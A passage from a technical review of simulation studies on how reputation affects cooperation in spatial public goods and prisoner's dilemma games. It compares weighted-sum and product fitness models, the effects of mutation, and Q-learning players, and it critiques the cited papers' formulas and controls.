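Zhang, Yao and colleagues write that players above the threshold have higher fitness as a result. But the imitation rule depends only on the difference between two players, i and j, and the threshold is the same for both:

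fitness_i − fitness_j = (1 − w)(payoff_i − payoff_j) + w(score_i − score_j)/20

The threshold cancels out, so it affects copying only through the fines. With a threshold of zero, no group can fall below it and nobody pays a fine, so that curve shows the effect of the reputation term alone.

On that curve, cooperators take over completely when payoff's share of fitness is below 0.36, which means w is above 0.64 and B, the payoff value of a full reputation, is above 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8. At lower reputation weights, the share of cooperators drops quickly from 1 to 0. With thresholds of 4 or more, fines allow some cooperators to survive where they would otherwise die out.

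The paper gives no multiplier for this curve, though the critical weight depends on it. At a multiplier of 2.5, which the paper uses for most of its other runs, a cooperator in a well-mixed population gives up 2.5 per round, so a B of 1.8 would be enough only if the lattice also helped cooperators. At a multiplier of 3.3, interpolating between the lattice thresholds without reputation (3.74) and with B = 1 (2.8) suggests that cooperators would begin to survive at a much lower B of about 0.5, or a w of about 0.3.

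The printed imitation formula has its sign reversed. It is meant to give the probability that player i copies player j, but its value falls as j becomes fitter. According to the text below it, i will certainly copy a fitter j when noise is near zero. The formula would be correct for the probability that j copies i. The simulations must have used the usual rule, because the reversed one would have spread the behaviour of low scorers at high w, and the population would have ended in defection.

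The paper's pictures of growing clusters come from runs with w = 0.5, a multiplier of 2.5 and a fine of 0.2 per group. A defector fined in all five groups loses 1 per round, as much as a full reputation is worth at this weight. With a threshold of zero, no one is fined and defectors take over the whole lattice. With thresholds of 4 and 12, cooperators gather into clusters after about 100 steps. Players with low scores then copy high-scoring cooperators and build up good scores themselves. With a threshold of 16, no defectors remain.

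A higher threshold also makes the fines start earlier. When five scores are drawn at random between 0 and 20, their average is below 4 in fewer than 1% of groups, below 12 in about 78% and below 16 in more than 99%. At the highest threshold, nearly every defector is fined from the first round, before the reputation term can help cooperators. The success of high thresholds is therefore better evidence for early punishment than for the reputation term.

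Large fines can sustain cooperation even when it produces no net gain for the group. With a threshold of 1, a fine of 0.25 lowers the multiplier that cooperators need to survive from 2.8 to 2.1, and a fine of 0.5 lowers it to 1.1. (A figure caption lists these values in reverse order.) With a fine of 0.75, cooperators survive at a multiplier of 1, where the pot returns exactly what the members put in. At that multiplier, a contributor gives up 4 per round but can avoid fines of up to 3.75 and earn a reputation worth 1.

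### A prisoner's dilemma in which reputation also changes the game

*Dynamic Evolution of Cooperation Based on Adaptive Reputation Threshold and Game Transition* (Yue, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies the weighted sum to a prisoner's dilemma with 2,500 players. Some runs use a square lattice, and others use a small-world network in which players have ten neighbours on average. A small-world network is a regular network with some links reconnected at random, so that a few steps connect any two players. Scores run from 0 to 2 and enter fitness without rescaling, so B is 2w/(1 − w).

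In the basic version of the game, a cooperator gives up 1 and the other player receives 1.1. On the lattice, cooperation collapses when payoff's share of fitness reaches about 0.4 (w = 0.6, B = 3). On the small-world network, it collapses at about 0.25 (w = 0.75, B = 6).

However, scores also decide which game players play in this model. A player whose score is above the population average has a high reputation. Two players with high reputations play a high-value game, two with low reputations play the basic game, and a mixed pair plays the high-value game with probability p. In the high-value game, two cooperators each get the average of their scores minus the cost, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets only half its own score.

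Suppose a lone defector on the lattice has a score of 0 after defecting, and the cooperators around it all have a score of 2. It earns nothing from its neighbours in the high-value game and 1.1 from each in the basic game, for an average of 4.4 × (1 − p). Each neighbour earns 1 from each of three cooperators and loses 1 by cooperating with the defector, for a total of 2. The defector therefore has the lower payoff when p is above about 0.55. When p is 0, its payoff is 2.4 higher than a neighbour's, and B has to make up the difference.

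The simulations agree with this calculation. At p = 0.9, cooperators dominate the lattice even when payoff's share is 0.5 or 0.6 (the paper's text and caption give different values), where B is only 2 or 1.3. On the small-world network at the same p, the average score doesn't collapse until payoff's share rises from 0.7 to 0.8 and B falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The critical values of 3 and 6 therefore cannot apply at every p. Much of the cooperation occurs because a good score gives access to a better game.

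That advantage takes time to appear. When a cooperator with a full score starts to defect, it still plays the high-value game and earns 1 from each of its four neighbours, twice what they earn in total. Its score then falls faster than it would among other defectors, because exploiting a cooperator lowers reputation twice as much as defecting against a defector. The appraisal rule under which a lone defector loses reputation most slowly has the opposite effect.

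Yue and colleagues also report that cooperators still dominate when the benefit in the basic game rises from 1.1 to 2, which they treat as a stronger temptation. But the higher benefit raises the payoff for mutual cooperation as much as the payoff for exploiting a cooperator. Defecting saves a cost of 1 at either value, while the ratio of benefit to cost nearly doubles. If anything, the dilemma becomes easier, so this result is weak evidence that reputation sustains cooperation under stronger temptation.

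### Comparing the critical weights

Papers sometimes define the weight in opposite directions. Yue and colleagues, for instance, call payoff's share the "reputation sensitivity factor", although reputation matters less as the factor rises. The table converts the critical values to w and then to B.

| Study | Game and network | Critical w | Range of reputation | Critical B | Cost of cooperating, well-mixed |
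|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yao and colleagues, no fines | Public goods game, lattice | 0.64 | 1 | 1.8 | 5 minus the multiplier |
| Yue and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma, lattice | 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Yue and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma, small-world network | 0.75 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

The first two weights are nearly equal, but the second gives a bonus about 70% larger. A B of 3 requires a w of 0.75 in the model by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 0.6 in the one by Yue and colleagues, and only 1/3 in the learning models of Li and colleagues and *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* at b = 1.5. A sentence such as "cooperation prevails when reputation makes up 60% of fitness" therefore can't be interpreted without the scale.

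The studies are not fully comparable even in terms of B, because a player with more neighbours incurs the cost of cooperating more often. On the small-world network, a B of 6 covers 60% of the cost of ten cooperative acts. On the lattice, a B of 3 covers 75% of the cost of four. The small-world network looks harder for cooperators by raw weight or by B, but it needs a slightly smaller bonus per act. Both critical values are approximate and depend on p, so the difference between 60% and 75% may not be meaningful.

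A proper control would switch reputation off and leave everything else unchanged. The zero-threshold curve of Zhang, Yao and colleagues comes closest, because raising payoff's share shrinks the reputation term and changes nothing else in the rules. Their other runs without fines still have w = 0.5. They describe the results of those runs as similar to an earlier study of the game without reputation, though cooperators survive at a much lower multiplier. Yue and colleagues run their model with w = 0, but reputation scores still determine which game each pair plays.

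### Scores that depend on the neighbours

In all these models a player raises its score by cooperating, so the reputation term rewards cooperators directly. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions*, instead base the score on how many of a player's neighbours cooperate, and the player's own behaviour has no direct effect on it. On average the score falls by 0.2 per round if no neighbours cooperate, stays the same if one does, and rises by 0.1 if two do and by 0.3 if three or more do.

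A defector surrounded by four cooperators gains reputation as fast as they do. A lone cooperator among defectors loses reputation, while the defectors exploiting it do not. Along a straight boundary between cooperators and defectors, each cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and gains 0.3 per round, while the defector facing it has only one cooperating neighbour and gains nothing. Reputation therefore gives cooperators in a cluster an advantage over defectors outside it, but not over a defector inside it.

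The copying rule also differs from weighted-sum fitness because it takes a weighted average of two copying probabilities, one based on the difference in payoff and the other on the difference in reputation. In a weighted sum, a large enough lead in reputation can outweigh any lead in payoff. Under the copying rule, a reputation weight of 0.2 limits reputation's contribution to the probability to 20 percentage points, so the weight has no equivalent in B.

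With 1,600 players, cooperation rises steadily with the reputation weight on both a square lattice and a small-world network. Since the score doesn't directly reward cooperating, this is better evidence that reputation can support clusters of cooperators than another model with a direct bonus would be. But the effect is small compared with a second mechanism, in which two players who both cooperate move on to a more valuable game. When the benefit in that game exceeds the benefit in the ordinary one by more than 1.6 times the cost, the whole population ends up cooperating.

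Setting the reputation weight to zero doesn't give a reputation-free control here either, because players still use a fitness that includes reputation to choose whom to consider copying. Chance also affects which strategy takes over. With a benefit of 2.5 in the better game and 1.1 in the ordinary one, 938 of 1,000 runs on the lattice ended with only cooperators and 62 with only defectors.

More noise also helps cooperators in this model, especially on the lattice. This is probably because reputation scores have no upper limit. After 2,000 steps on the lattice, the average score in one set of runs was about 275, with a standard deviation of 71. Noise of 10 masks a payoff difference of a few units but hardly affects a reputation difference of 70, so raising the noise shifts influence from payoff to reputation even though the stated weight stays the same.

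### Rewards and fines for standing out

Two further models change the payoff of players whose scores differ from those around them. *Behavioral observability and reputational-preference–based rewarding mechanism promotes cooperation in spatial social dilemmas* (2020) describes a reward for a player's cooperating neighbours whose scores are above the average for all that player's neighbours. The reward's size changes over time. Cooperators gradually form close clusters that resist defectors. Defectors can never receive the reward, however good their scores, so the model rewards cooperation directly.

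Where players receive the reward also matters. Suppose scores have settled, with every cooperator at the maximum and every defector at the minimum. Deep inside a cluster, all scores are equal, so nobody is above average and nobody gets a reward. On a straight front, a cooperator scores above average among the neighbours of the defector opposite and among those of the cooperators on either side, so it receives the reward three times. A lone cooperator among defectors receives it four times. In the weak game with b = 1.5, a reward of just over 0.375 per neighbour would therefore make the lone cooperator fitter than the defectors exploiting it.

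The rule gives less help against a lone defector inside a cluster. All four of the defector's neighbours have the same score, so none stands out. Their other neighbours are surrounded only by cooperators and give no reward either. The cooperators competing directly with the defector therefore receive no reward, although some cooperators one step further away do.

In *Reputational preference-based payoff punishment promotes cooperation in spatial social dilemmas* (2021), by contrast, a defector pays a fine if its score is below the average of its direct neighbours, who share the cost of punishing it. In the simulations, this lowers the fitness of both cooperators and defectors but increases cooperation.

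A calculation with settled scores shows how both can be true. Suppose the punishers together lose as much as the defector does. A lone defector in a cluster then loses the whole fine, while each of its four neighbours loses a quarter of that amount. Everyone loses, but the defector's lead over each neighbour shrinks by three quarters of the fine. In the weak game with b = 1.5 that lead is 3, so a fine above 4 would put the defector behind.

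The same rule gives a lone cooperator among defectors no relative advantage. Each of its four neighbors loses one fine, and the cooperator loses a quarter of a fine for punishing each of them, which also adds up to one fine. Rewards of this kind therefore help rare cooperators, while fines help remove the last defectors.

Fines based on the local average can also shorten the lag between behaviour and reputation. With weighted-sum fitness, a cooperator that starts defecting may benefit from its old score for dozens of rounds. Under the fining rule, if all its neighbours have full scores, losing one point puts it below their average. The rule works more slowly at the edge of a cluster. If a new defector has three neighbours at 100 and one at 0, their average is 75, so a defector losing one point per round can defect for 25 rounds before the fines begin.

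The punishment model also covers the snowdrift game, where cooperation emerges and lasts more easily than in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators and defectors coexist in the snowdrift game for most parameter values. This is expected, since cooperating is already the better reply to a defector in that game.

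## Simulations that multiply payoff by reputation

When modellers multiply payoff by reputation, a good reputation helps high earners most and lowers the fitness of players with a negative payoff, whereas in a weighted sum it gives every cooperator the same bonus.

Feng, Han and colleagues (2024) test this in a prisoner's dilemma where an exploited cooperator loses r and the defector exploiting it gets 1 + r. Each player's reputation starts at 0 and stays between 0 and 2. It rises by a fixed amount when the player cooperates and falls by the same amount when the player defects. If that amount is 0.05, a player must cooperate 40 times in a row to go from 0 to 2. Players update by the imitation rule with K = 0.7, though in some versions they sometimes mutate instead. The 10,000 players occupy a square lattice, a small-world network or a scale-free network, in which a few players have very many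 neighbours. Each run lasts 100,000 steps, and results are averaged over ten runs.

Every reputation score starts at zero, so every player's fitness starts at zero whatever its payoff. In the first copying decisions, players are therefore as likely to copy as not. After one cooperative move the score is 0.05, so a payoff of 4 gives a fitness of only 0.2, and selection stays weak for some time. Cooperation still falls at first and then recovers as cooperators form clusters, much as it does without reputation.

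Under pure imitation, cooperators die out on all three networks when the temptation is high. At low temptations they survive, sometimes alongside defectors on the lattice and the small-world network. The scale-free network switches sharply from all defectors to all cooperators as the temptation falls. The lowest temptation in these runs was r = 0.1, nearly five times the 0.0211 at which cooperators vanished from a lattice without reputation in Hauert and Szabó's study. The two studies use different noise, but the gap is large enough to suggest that reputation helped cooperators survive.

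With a mutation rate of 0.2, cooperators survive at every temptation from 0.1 to 1.0 on every network, but never take over.

### Larger reputation steps help, then hurt

On the small-world network, with the mutation rate at 0.2, Feng and colleagues find that a larger step favours cooperators only when r is below about 0.5. Above that value, cooperation falls as the step grows, even though a larger step rewards each cooperative act more and punishes each defection more.

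The step size also changes how cooperation develops during a run. With steps up to 0.3, cooperation at high temptation falls for about ten rounds, then recovers slightly. With a step of 0.4, it falls and stays low at high temptation but rises from the start at low temptation. Feng and colleagues conclude that network reciprocity has practically disappeared at this step size.

They also measured average fitness at two values of the temptation r. At r = 0.1, a larger step raises the fitness of both cooperators and defectors, but cooperators gain more. At r = 0.7, a larger step lowers the fitness of both, and cooperators lose far more.

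Their explanation is that large steps destroy reputations quickly when many players defect, which makes the product of reputation and payoff less effective. Cooperators' fitness then falls sharply and defection spreads, a process they compare to a bank run. They also mention highly esteemed people who suffer badly from a scandal.

This account is hard to reconcile with the fitness measurements. Defection lowers the defector's own reputation score, so a rapid loss of reputation should hurt defectors most, but cooperators lose more fitness. The signs of the payoffs suggest a simpler explanation.

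### A good reputation makes losses worse

At r = 0.7, a cooperator among four defectors earns 4 × (−0.7) = −2.8. The best possible reputation doubles this to −5.6 and a reputation of zero cancels the loss, so the cooperator would be fitter with the worst reputation in the population.

| Cooperating neighbours out of four | Payoff at r = 0.7 | Fitness, reputation 0 | Fitness, reputation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
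| 0 | −2.8 | 0 | −5.6 |
| 1 | −1.1 | 0 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

A cooperator with no cooperating neighbours has a negative payoff at any temptation. With one, its payoff is negative when r exceeds 1/3. With two or more, its payoff is positive throughout the range that Feng and colleagues tested, except that with two it is zero at r = 1.

Defectors never have negative payoffs. A lone defector in a cluster of cooperators earns 4 × 1.7 = 6.8 at r = 0.7, but its fitness falls to zero once its reputation score does. Once scores have settled, any cooperator with a positive payoff is therefore fitter than every defector. This is a very large reward for cooperating, but it goes only to cooperators who already have enough cooperating neighbours.

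In a well-mixed population, the average cooperator's payoff is positive only if the share of cooperators exceeds r/(1 + r), which is 9% at r = 0.1, 33% at r = 0.5 and 41% at r = 0.7. Once the scores have settled, cooperation grows if it starts above that share and shrinks if it starts below it. A fixed reputation bonus in the same game has no such tipping point.

The step size determines how soon a new cooperator is penalised. Suppose everyone's score is zero and a player surrounded by defectors mutates into a cooperator at r = 0.7. With a step of 0.05, its fitness is 0.05 × (−2.8) = −0.14. If it then compares itself with a neighbour, it has a 55% probability of copying that defector. With a step of 0.5, its fitness is −1.4 and the probability is 88%. At r = 0.1, the probability is only 57% even with the larger step.

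These probabilities can greatly change the share of cooperators. In a well-mixed population with 20% mutation, if a cooperator that meets a defector has a 55% chance of switching to defection and a 45% chance of converting the defector, cooperators settle at about 40% of the population. If the chances are 88% and 12%, they settle at about 14%. This is a rough illustration, because payoffs change as cooperators become more common, but the effect is in the same direction as in the simulations at high temptation.

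Small steps may therefore help there because they nearly remove selection. A player that cooperates independently with probability 0.3 on each move has an average score of about 0.04 with a step of 0.05 and 0.3 with a step of 0.4. At a score of 0.04, a payoff difference of several units barely affects who copies whom, and mutation keeps the two behaviours roughly equally common.

Inside a cluster, large steps have the opposite effect, because they shorten the time in which a new defector benefits from its old score. At r = 0.7, a cooperator with a full score that starts defecting against four cooperators stays fitter than they are for 26 moves with a step of 0.05, but for only two with a step of 0.5. Large steps therefore protect clusters at any temptation. But at a mutation rate of 0.2, even a population in which imitation always produced cooperators would be about 10% defectors, so clusters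 never stay intact for long. When the temptation is high and most cooperators are scattered, the penalty for isolation probably outweighs the protection.

The snowdrift game offers a partial check. In the version that Feng and colleagues use, a cooperator who meets a defector gets a positive payoff, 1 − r. No payoff is negative, so a better reputation never lowers fitness. The reversal disappears, and larger steps increase cooperation at every temptation. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the games' different equilibria, since the best reply in the snowdrift game is to do the opposite of one's partner. Both explanations fit, but only the sign of the payoffs explains why a stronger reward for cooperating would reduce cooperation.

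A better test would add the constant r to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, which gives the exploited cooperator 0 and leaves the differences between payoffs unchanged. On a lattice without reputation, this would change nothing, because every player has four neighbours and the imitation rule depends only on payoff differences. *Asymmetric evolutionary games with environmental feedback* (2018) notes that whether payoffs are positive or negative normally has no consequences for the dynamics. But when payoffs are multiplied by reputation, the same dilemma can produce different results depending on where the modeller sets the zero point of the payoff scale.

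Evolutionary theorists typically avoid negative fitness by converting payoff into fitness with a function that is positive and rises with payoff, as *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* (2015) requires. The linear form, 1 + s × payoff, meets this requirement only if s, the strength of selection, is small enough. The exponential form, exp(s × payoff), always meets it, and *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) calls it the most versatile mapping.

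Multiplying the exponential form by reputation would solve the sign problem, since a better score would then raise fitness whatever the payoff. But taking logarithms gives

ln(fitness) = ln(reputation) + s × payoff

Under a copying rule that depends on fitness ratios, the repaired product is again a sum of a payoff term and a reputation term. It gives isolated cooperators the same kind of bonus as a weighted sum, so it loses the feature that distinguished it from one.

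A later model by Zhang and colleagues, in which scores depend on how many neighbours cooperate, also multiplies payoff by a reputation factor, which starts at 1 and can range from 0 to 4. They use the product to choose which neighbour a player considers copying. Because the product can be negative, they rescale it to run from 0 to 1 among the candidates. Rescaling gives valid probabilities but keeps the candidates in the same order, so an exploited cooperator with a good reputation still ranks below an equally exploited one with a bad reputation. Varying the factor's maximum between 3.5 and 4.5 has little effect on cooperation.

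In one variant, Zhang and colleagues also used the product to determine whether the player copies the chosen neighbour. On the small-world network, a few lone defectors survived for a long time among cooperators because their cooperating neighbours gave them both a high payoff and a high score. The population still eventually became all cooperators.

### What mutation adds

Feng and colleagues mainly compare imitation alone with imitation plus mutation. They call the version without mutation "traditional", but it still defines fitness as reputation times payoff. The study has no control without reputation, so it cannot measure how much reputation contributes. A proper control would fix every reputation score at 1. Setting the reputation step to zero would not work, because all scores, and therefore all fitness values, would stay at zero and players would copy at random.

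Mutation alone explains why cooperators survive at every level of temptation. When a fifth of updating players pick a behaviour at random, about 10% of all players would be cooperators even if imitation removed every cooperator it could. Feng and colleagues point out that the share is always higher than mutation alone would suggest, and see this as synergy between mutation and imitation. However, random copying would raise the share to 50%, so a share between 10% and 50% shows only that selection against cooperators is weaker than it could be.

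At a mutation rate of 0.4 and r = 1, for example, the share of cooperators drops to about 25%, then settles at 40%. Mutation alone would guarantee about 20%. Since mutation is equally likely to produce either behaviour, a share of 40% means that imitation still favoured defectors.

The results at low temptation are better evidence that reputation helps cooperators. At r = 0.1 and 0.3, the share of cooperators falls towards 50% as the mutation rate rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The share must therefore have been above 50% at a mutation rate of 0.1, so selection favoured cooperators. Feng and colleagues warn that reputation becomes much less effective once the mutation rate exceeds 0.2.

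In games without reputation, a little mutation tends to reduce cooperation, because new defectors appear inside clusters. In *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks*, Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (2017) simulated 961 players on a lattice at r = 0.005, a much milder dilemma than any in Feng and colleagues' study. Switching 1% of updating players to the opposite behaviour cut the share of cooperators from 55% to 28%. On a random network where everyone also had four neighbours, the share fell from 58% to 41%.

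On Ichinose and colleagues' scale-free network, mutation increased cooperation in runs that began with 20% cooperators, although they conclude that it always harms cooperation. Without mutation, 93 of 500 such runs ended in full cooperation and the other 407 in full defection, for an average of 19% cooperators. Mutation can bring cooperation back after it has died out, and with 1% mutation the average was about 48%. In runs that began with 80% cooperators, 1% mutation lowered the average from 97% to about 48%.

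Takesue (2019), in *Roles of mutation rate and co-existence of multiple strategy updating rules*, finds the same non-monotonic pattern in the weak game with eight neighbours. As mutation becomes more frequent, the share of cooperators falls, then rises again once behaviour is almost random. This model does not include reputation, so reputation isn't needed to explain why Feng and colleagues' cooperators survive at high temptation.

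Takesue also studied players who switch behaviour when their payoff falls below a fixed aspiration, rather than imitating others. Mutation had less effect on populations with many such players, because dissatisfied defectors kept returning to cooperation. Imitators had no comparable way to recover once mutation had broken up their clusters.

In the snowdrift game, Feng and colleagues find that mutation always lowers cooperation. At low temptation, imitation alone leads to full cooperation on all three networks, while a mutation rate of 0.2 keeps the share of cooperators at or below 80%. The loss is smallest on the lattice at high temptation, where clustering gives cooperators little help. In this game, there is little lost cooperation for mutation to restore, and it keeps introducing defectors into populations that would otherwise have none.

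In the model by Zhang and colleagues, mutation can also be biased toward cooperation or defection. Cooperation collapses when mutation is fairly frequent (up to 10% of updates) and mostly produces defectors, but it remains dominant when mutation is rare or mostly produces cooperators.

### Reputation that raises the return on group projects

In three other models, reputation scales the gains from public goods games instead of prisoner's dilemmas. Two of them multiply only the common pot by reputation, before subtracting players' contributions. This avoids the sign problem, because a good reputation cannot increase a loss.

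He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation assimilation mechanism for sustaining cooperation*, use a public goods game on a 50 × 50 lattice in which each group's multiplier depends on the reputation of the player at its centre:

multiplier = basic multiplier + bonus × (centre's score / 100)

Players are also more likely to consider copying neighbours with high scores, but whether they copy them depends only on payoff. Under "assimilation", a player's new score combines its old score with the average of its neighbours' scores, plus a few points for cooperating or minus the same number for defecting.

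With a basic multiplier of 2, a bonus of 2 and a strong preference for well-regarded neighbours, defectors spread quickly for about ten steps. By step 100, a few compact clusters of cooperators are growing, and by step 500 cooperators dominate the lattice. On a small-world network, clusters form more slowly, but cooperation ends up slightly higher.

He and colleagues report three ways in which cooperation collapses at a basic multiplier of 2:

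- The bonus and the preference for high scores are both small.
- The bonus is zero, even if players strongly prefer to copy neighbours with high scores.
- Cooperating and defecting do not change the score, even if the bonus is 2.

In the zero-bonus runs, reputation affects which neighbours players imitate but not their payoffs. Imitating respected neighbours is not enough to sustain cooperation in this game; cooperators also need the higher payoff that reputation brings.

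In the runs where behaviour doesn't affect scores, the average score stays near 50, so the typical group has a multiplier of about 3. When behaviour does affect scores, the multiplier ranges from 2 for groups centred on players with a score of zero to 4 for groups centred on players with full scores. A bonus of 2 therefore lifts cooperative clusters above 3.74, the multiplier at which Zhu and colleagues found that clustering alone kept some cooperators alive. To show how much reputation adds beyond that, He and colleagues would need a run with a uniform multiplier of 4.

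Assimilation also protects defectors, because reputation in this model rewards cooperative neighbourhoods, including the defectors in them. Suppose a lone defector sits among cooperators with scores of 100, a player's own past counts for half of its score, and each act is worth 5 points. The defector's score then settles at 90, because its neighbours' high scores keep pulling it back up. It earns about 15.8 per round, and each neighbour earns 13.2. If every group had a multiplier of 4, they would earn 16 and 13.4, so the defector's lead is 2.6 either way.

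In the public goods game by Zhu and colleagues, a group's average reputation score determines how contributions add up. Each additional cooperator's contribution is worth more than the last if the average reaches a threshold (synergy), and less if it doesn't (discounting). When either effect has a strength of 0.1, successive contributions are worth 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on in a high-reputation group, and 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on in a low-reputation group.

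At a basic multiplier of 3.5 and a threshold of 50, cooperators die out when this strength is 0.04, survive alongside defectors at 0.05, and take over the whole population at 0.15. In a high-reputation group of five cooperators, strengths of 0.04 and 0.05 have the same effect as ordinary multipliers of 3.79 and 3.87. Cooperators thus start to survive at an effective multiplier close to the 3.74 they need without reputation. At a strength of 0.15, the fifth player to contribute gets back 1.22 for a contribution of 1. Defecting from a fully cooperative, high-reputation group then lowers a player's payoff, so the dilemma has disappeared inside the clusters.

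A threshold of zero can serve as a control for reputation, because every group then qualifies for synergy, whatever its members have done. At a basic multiplier of 3.3 and a strength of 0.1, Zhu and colleagues find about the same share of cooperators at thresholds from 0 to 60. In this range, cooperation depends on the synergy and hardly at all on reputation. But raising the threshold from 0 to 10 slightly increases the average payoff of cooperators and lowers that of defectors, while higher thresholds reduce both.

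If the threshold rises too far, cooperation suddenly drops to zero. Cooperators then take so long to reach the scores that qualify them for synergy that defectors overrun their clusters first. Scores start at random between 0 and 100 and change by one point per step, so a cluster with an average score of 50 needs 30 steps to reach a threshold of 80, and its contributions are discounted until then. With weaker synergy or a lower basic multiplier, cooperation instead declines gradually as the threshold rises.

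The performance appraisal model by Li and colleagues is also a public goods game, but it comes closer to product fitness:

fitness = payoff × [1 + strength × (score − population average) / 20]

Scores run from 0 to 20. Players share part of each pot equally, and the rest follows their neighbours' ratings.

The model still has a milder form of the sign problem. With a multiplier of 3 and equal sharing, a lone cooperator contributes 5 across its five groups and gets 3 back, for a payoff of −2. Its fitness is −3.2 if its score is 20, the population average is close to 0, and the strength is 0.6.

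With half of the pot shared equally and no effect of reputation on fitness, cooperation appears when the multiplier exceeds 2.7. With 60% shared equally and a reputation effect of strength 0.5, it appears at about 2.0, even though ratings affect less of the pay. Reputation's effect on fitness therefore lowers the threshold by at least 0.7 here. Li and colleagues treat fully equal sharing as the traditional game, with a threshold of 3.4, but reputation still affected fitness in those runs, with a strength of 0.5. Comparing this with the threshold of 3.74 in Zhu and colleagues suggests that reputation alone lowers the threshold by only about 0.3, though the studies use different noise. Multiplying payoff by reputation seems to help more when cooperators are already paid better.

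Cooperation collapses when the equal share is too large. At a multiplier of 3 and a strength of 0.6, cooperators spread if 75% of the pot is shared equally. At 95%, they shrink to a few small clusters by step 10 and disappear by step 1,000, even though they have better scores than the defectors around them. Li and colleagues attribute this to there being no payoff gap at the edges and to the clusters being too small to contain high earners. At a strength of 0.25, cooperators survive an equal share of 90% on the lattice but not on the small-world network, while shares of 70% or less lead to full cooperation on both.

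## Simulations in which players learn from their own rewards

Players in the previous simulations copied a neighbour if it was fitter. In a newer group of models, players ignore how well their neighbours do and learn from the results of their own moves. Most of these models use Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which a player keeps an estimate of what each move is worth and usually makes the move with the highest estimate. When the reward that players learn from includes a reputation term, that term directly rewards them for cooperating.

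### How Q-learning works

In the two models closest to weighted-sum fitness, a player remembers only its own last move. It keeps a table with four entries, one for each combination of last move and next move. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Last move | Value of cooperating next | Value of defecting next |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Q(C, C) = 10 | Q(C, D) = 9 |
| Defected | Q(D, C) = 9.5 | Q(D, D) = 8 |

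A player that cooperated last time looks at the top row and cooperates again, because 10 is more than 9. It then receives a reward and corrects the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [reward + γ × best Q(a, ·)]

Here s is the player's previous move and a is the move the player has just made. "Best Q(a, ·)" is the higher of the two entries in the row for a, from which the player will choose next. The learning rate α is the share of the old estimate that the new experience replaces. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count compared with the present one. Both lie between 0 and 1.

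With α = 0.1, γ = 0.95 and a reward of 0.6, the new value of Q(C, C) is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.95 × 10) = 10.01. The other three entries stay the same, so a player that always chose the move with the highest Q-value would never learn the current value of defecting. Each player therefore makes a random move with a small probability ε, the exploration rate.

Two such learners can sometimes cooperate without any reputation. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happens in a repeated two-player game with r = 0.2 if the players learn slowly and weight later rewards heavily. Cooperation in a reputation model with the same kind of learner may therefore be partly due to the learning itself.

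An imitator surrounded by cooperators has no defector to copy, but a learner in the same position sometimes defects at random and discovers that this earns 4b in the weak game instead of 4. Defecting gains n(b − 1) when n neighbours cooperate, so the players a cluster shelters most, those with the most cooperating neighbours, also gain the most by defecting.

### Payoff and reputation in one reward

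Du and colleagues put the weighted sum into this framework with few other changes in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*. Players on a square lattice play the weak game with four neighbours, and their scores rise or fall by one point per round on a scale of 0 to 100. The reward is

reward = (1 − w) × payoff/(4b) + w × score/100

All table entries start at zero and the initial scores are random. Each run lasts 100,000 steps, and the results are averages over the last 5,000. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, cooperation increases with w at every temptation tested. But the more detailed results come from very mild dilemmas, with b at 1.02 or 1.05. At b = 1.05, a player that defects against four cooperators earns only 0.2 more than the 4 it would get by cooperating.

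Du and colleagues find two regimes in which reputation has no effect. In one, the learning rate α is close to zero and cooperation stays low for every w. At α = 0 the table never changes, so rewards cannot influence behaviour. At α = 0.00001, each update moves an entry only a hundred-thousandth of the way to its new estimate, so the table is still far from trained after 100,000 steps. The boundary of this regime therefore probably depends on the length of the run.

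The effect also vanishes as the discount factor γ approaches one. Du and colleagues explain that expectations about the distant future then hide the immediate advantage of a good reputation. Slow convergence may also contribute. If a player repeats one move for a constant reward, its estimate of the move's value approaches reward/(1 − γ) and takes about 1/[α(1 − γ)] rounds to get most of the way there. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, that is 200 rounds for γ = 0.95 and 10,000 for γ = 0.999. At γ = 1 the estimate grows without limit.

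Between these extremes, cooperation is highest at intermediate values of both parameters. In runs with w = 0.3, γ = 0.95 and b = 1.05, cooperators come to fill most of the lattice at α = 0.1. At α = 0.3 they start to consolidate later, and small groups of defectors last longer. A series with α = 0.1 gives small, broken clusters at γ = 0.6, large connected ones at γ = 0.9, and clusters that stop growing at γ = 1. (The text gives w as 0.3 for this series and the caption as 0.6.)

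Cooperators form looser clusters than they do among imitating players. At w = 0.5, α = 0.8 and γ = 0.6, they form larger groups over time, but compact pockets of defectors survive inside these groups and the boundaries stay ragged. One would expect this because players can start to defect anywhere.

Even at w = 1, a few scattered defectors remain. Payoff no longer counts at that weight, so they gain nothing by defecting. Exploration accounts for at least some of them, because with ε = 0.01, one move in 200 is a random defection.

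Du and colleagues conclude that reputation strengthens network reciprocity. But network reciprocity cannot explain cooperation at w = 1, where a player's reward is its own reputation score, which its neighbours do not affect. A player with no neighbours would learn to cooperate just as well. At lower weights, clustering among cooperators might contribute, and a run in which players met new neighbours every round would show by how much.

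### From defection to a checkerboard to cooperation

In their study of adaptive exploration, Li and colleagues use the same four-entry table at much higher temptations. Their lattice has 200 × 200 players, and α and γ are both 0.8. They also make two other changes.

When a player's score is below 50, cooperating adds δ points and defecting subtracts 1. At 50 or above, cooperating adds 1 point and defecting subtracts δ. In the main runs, δ is 3.

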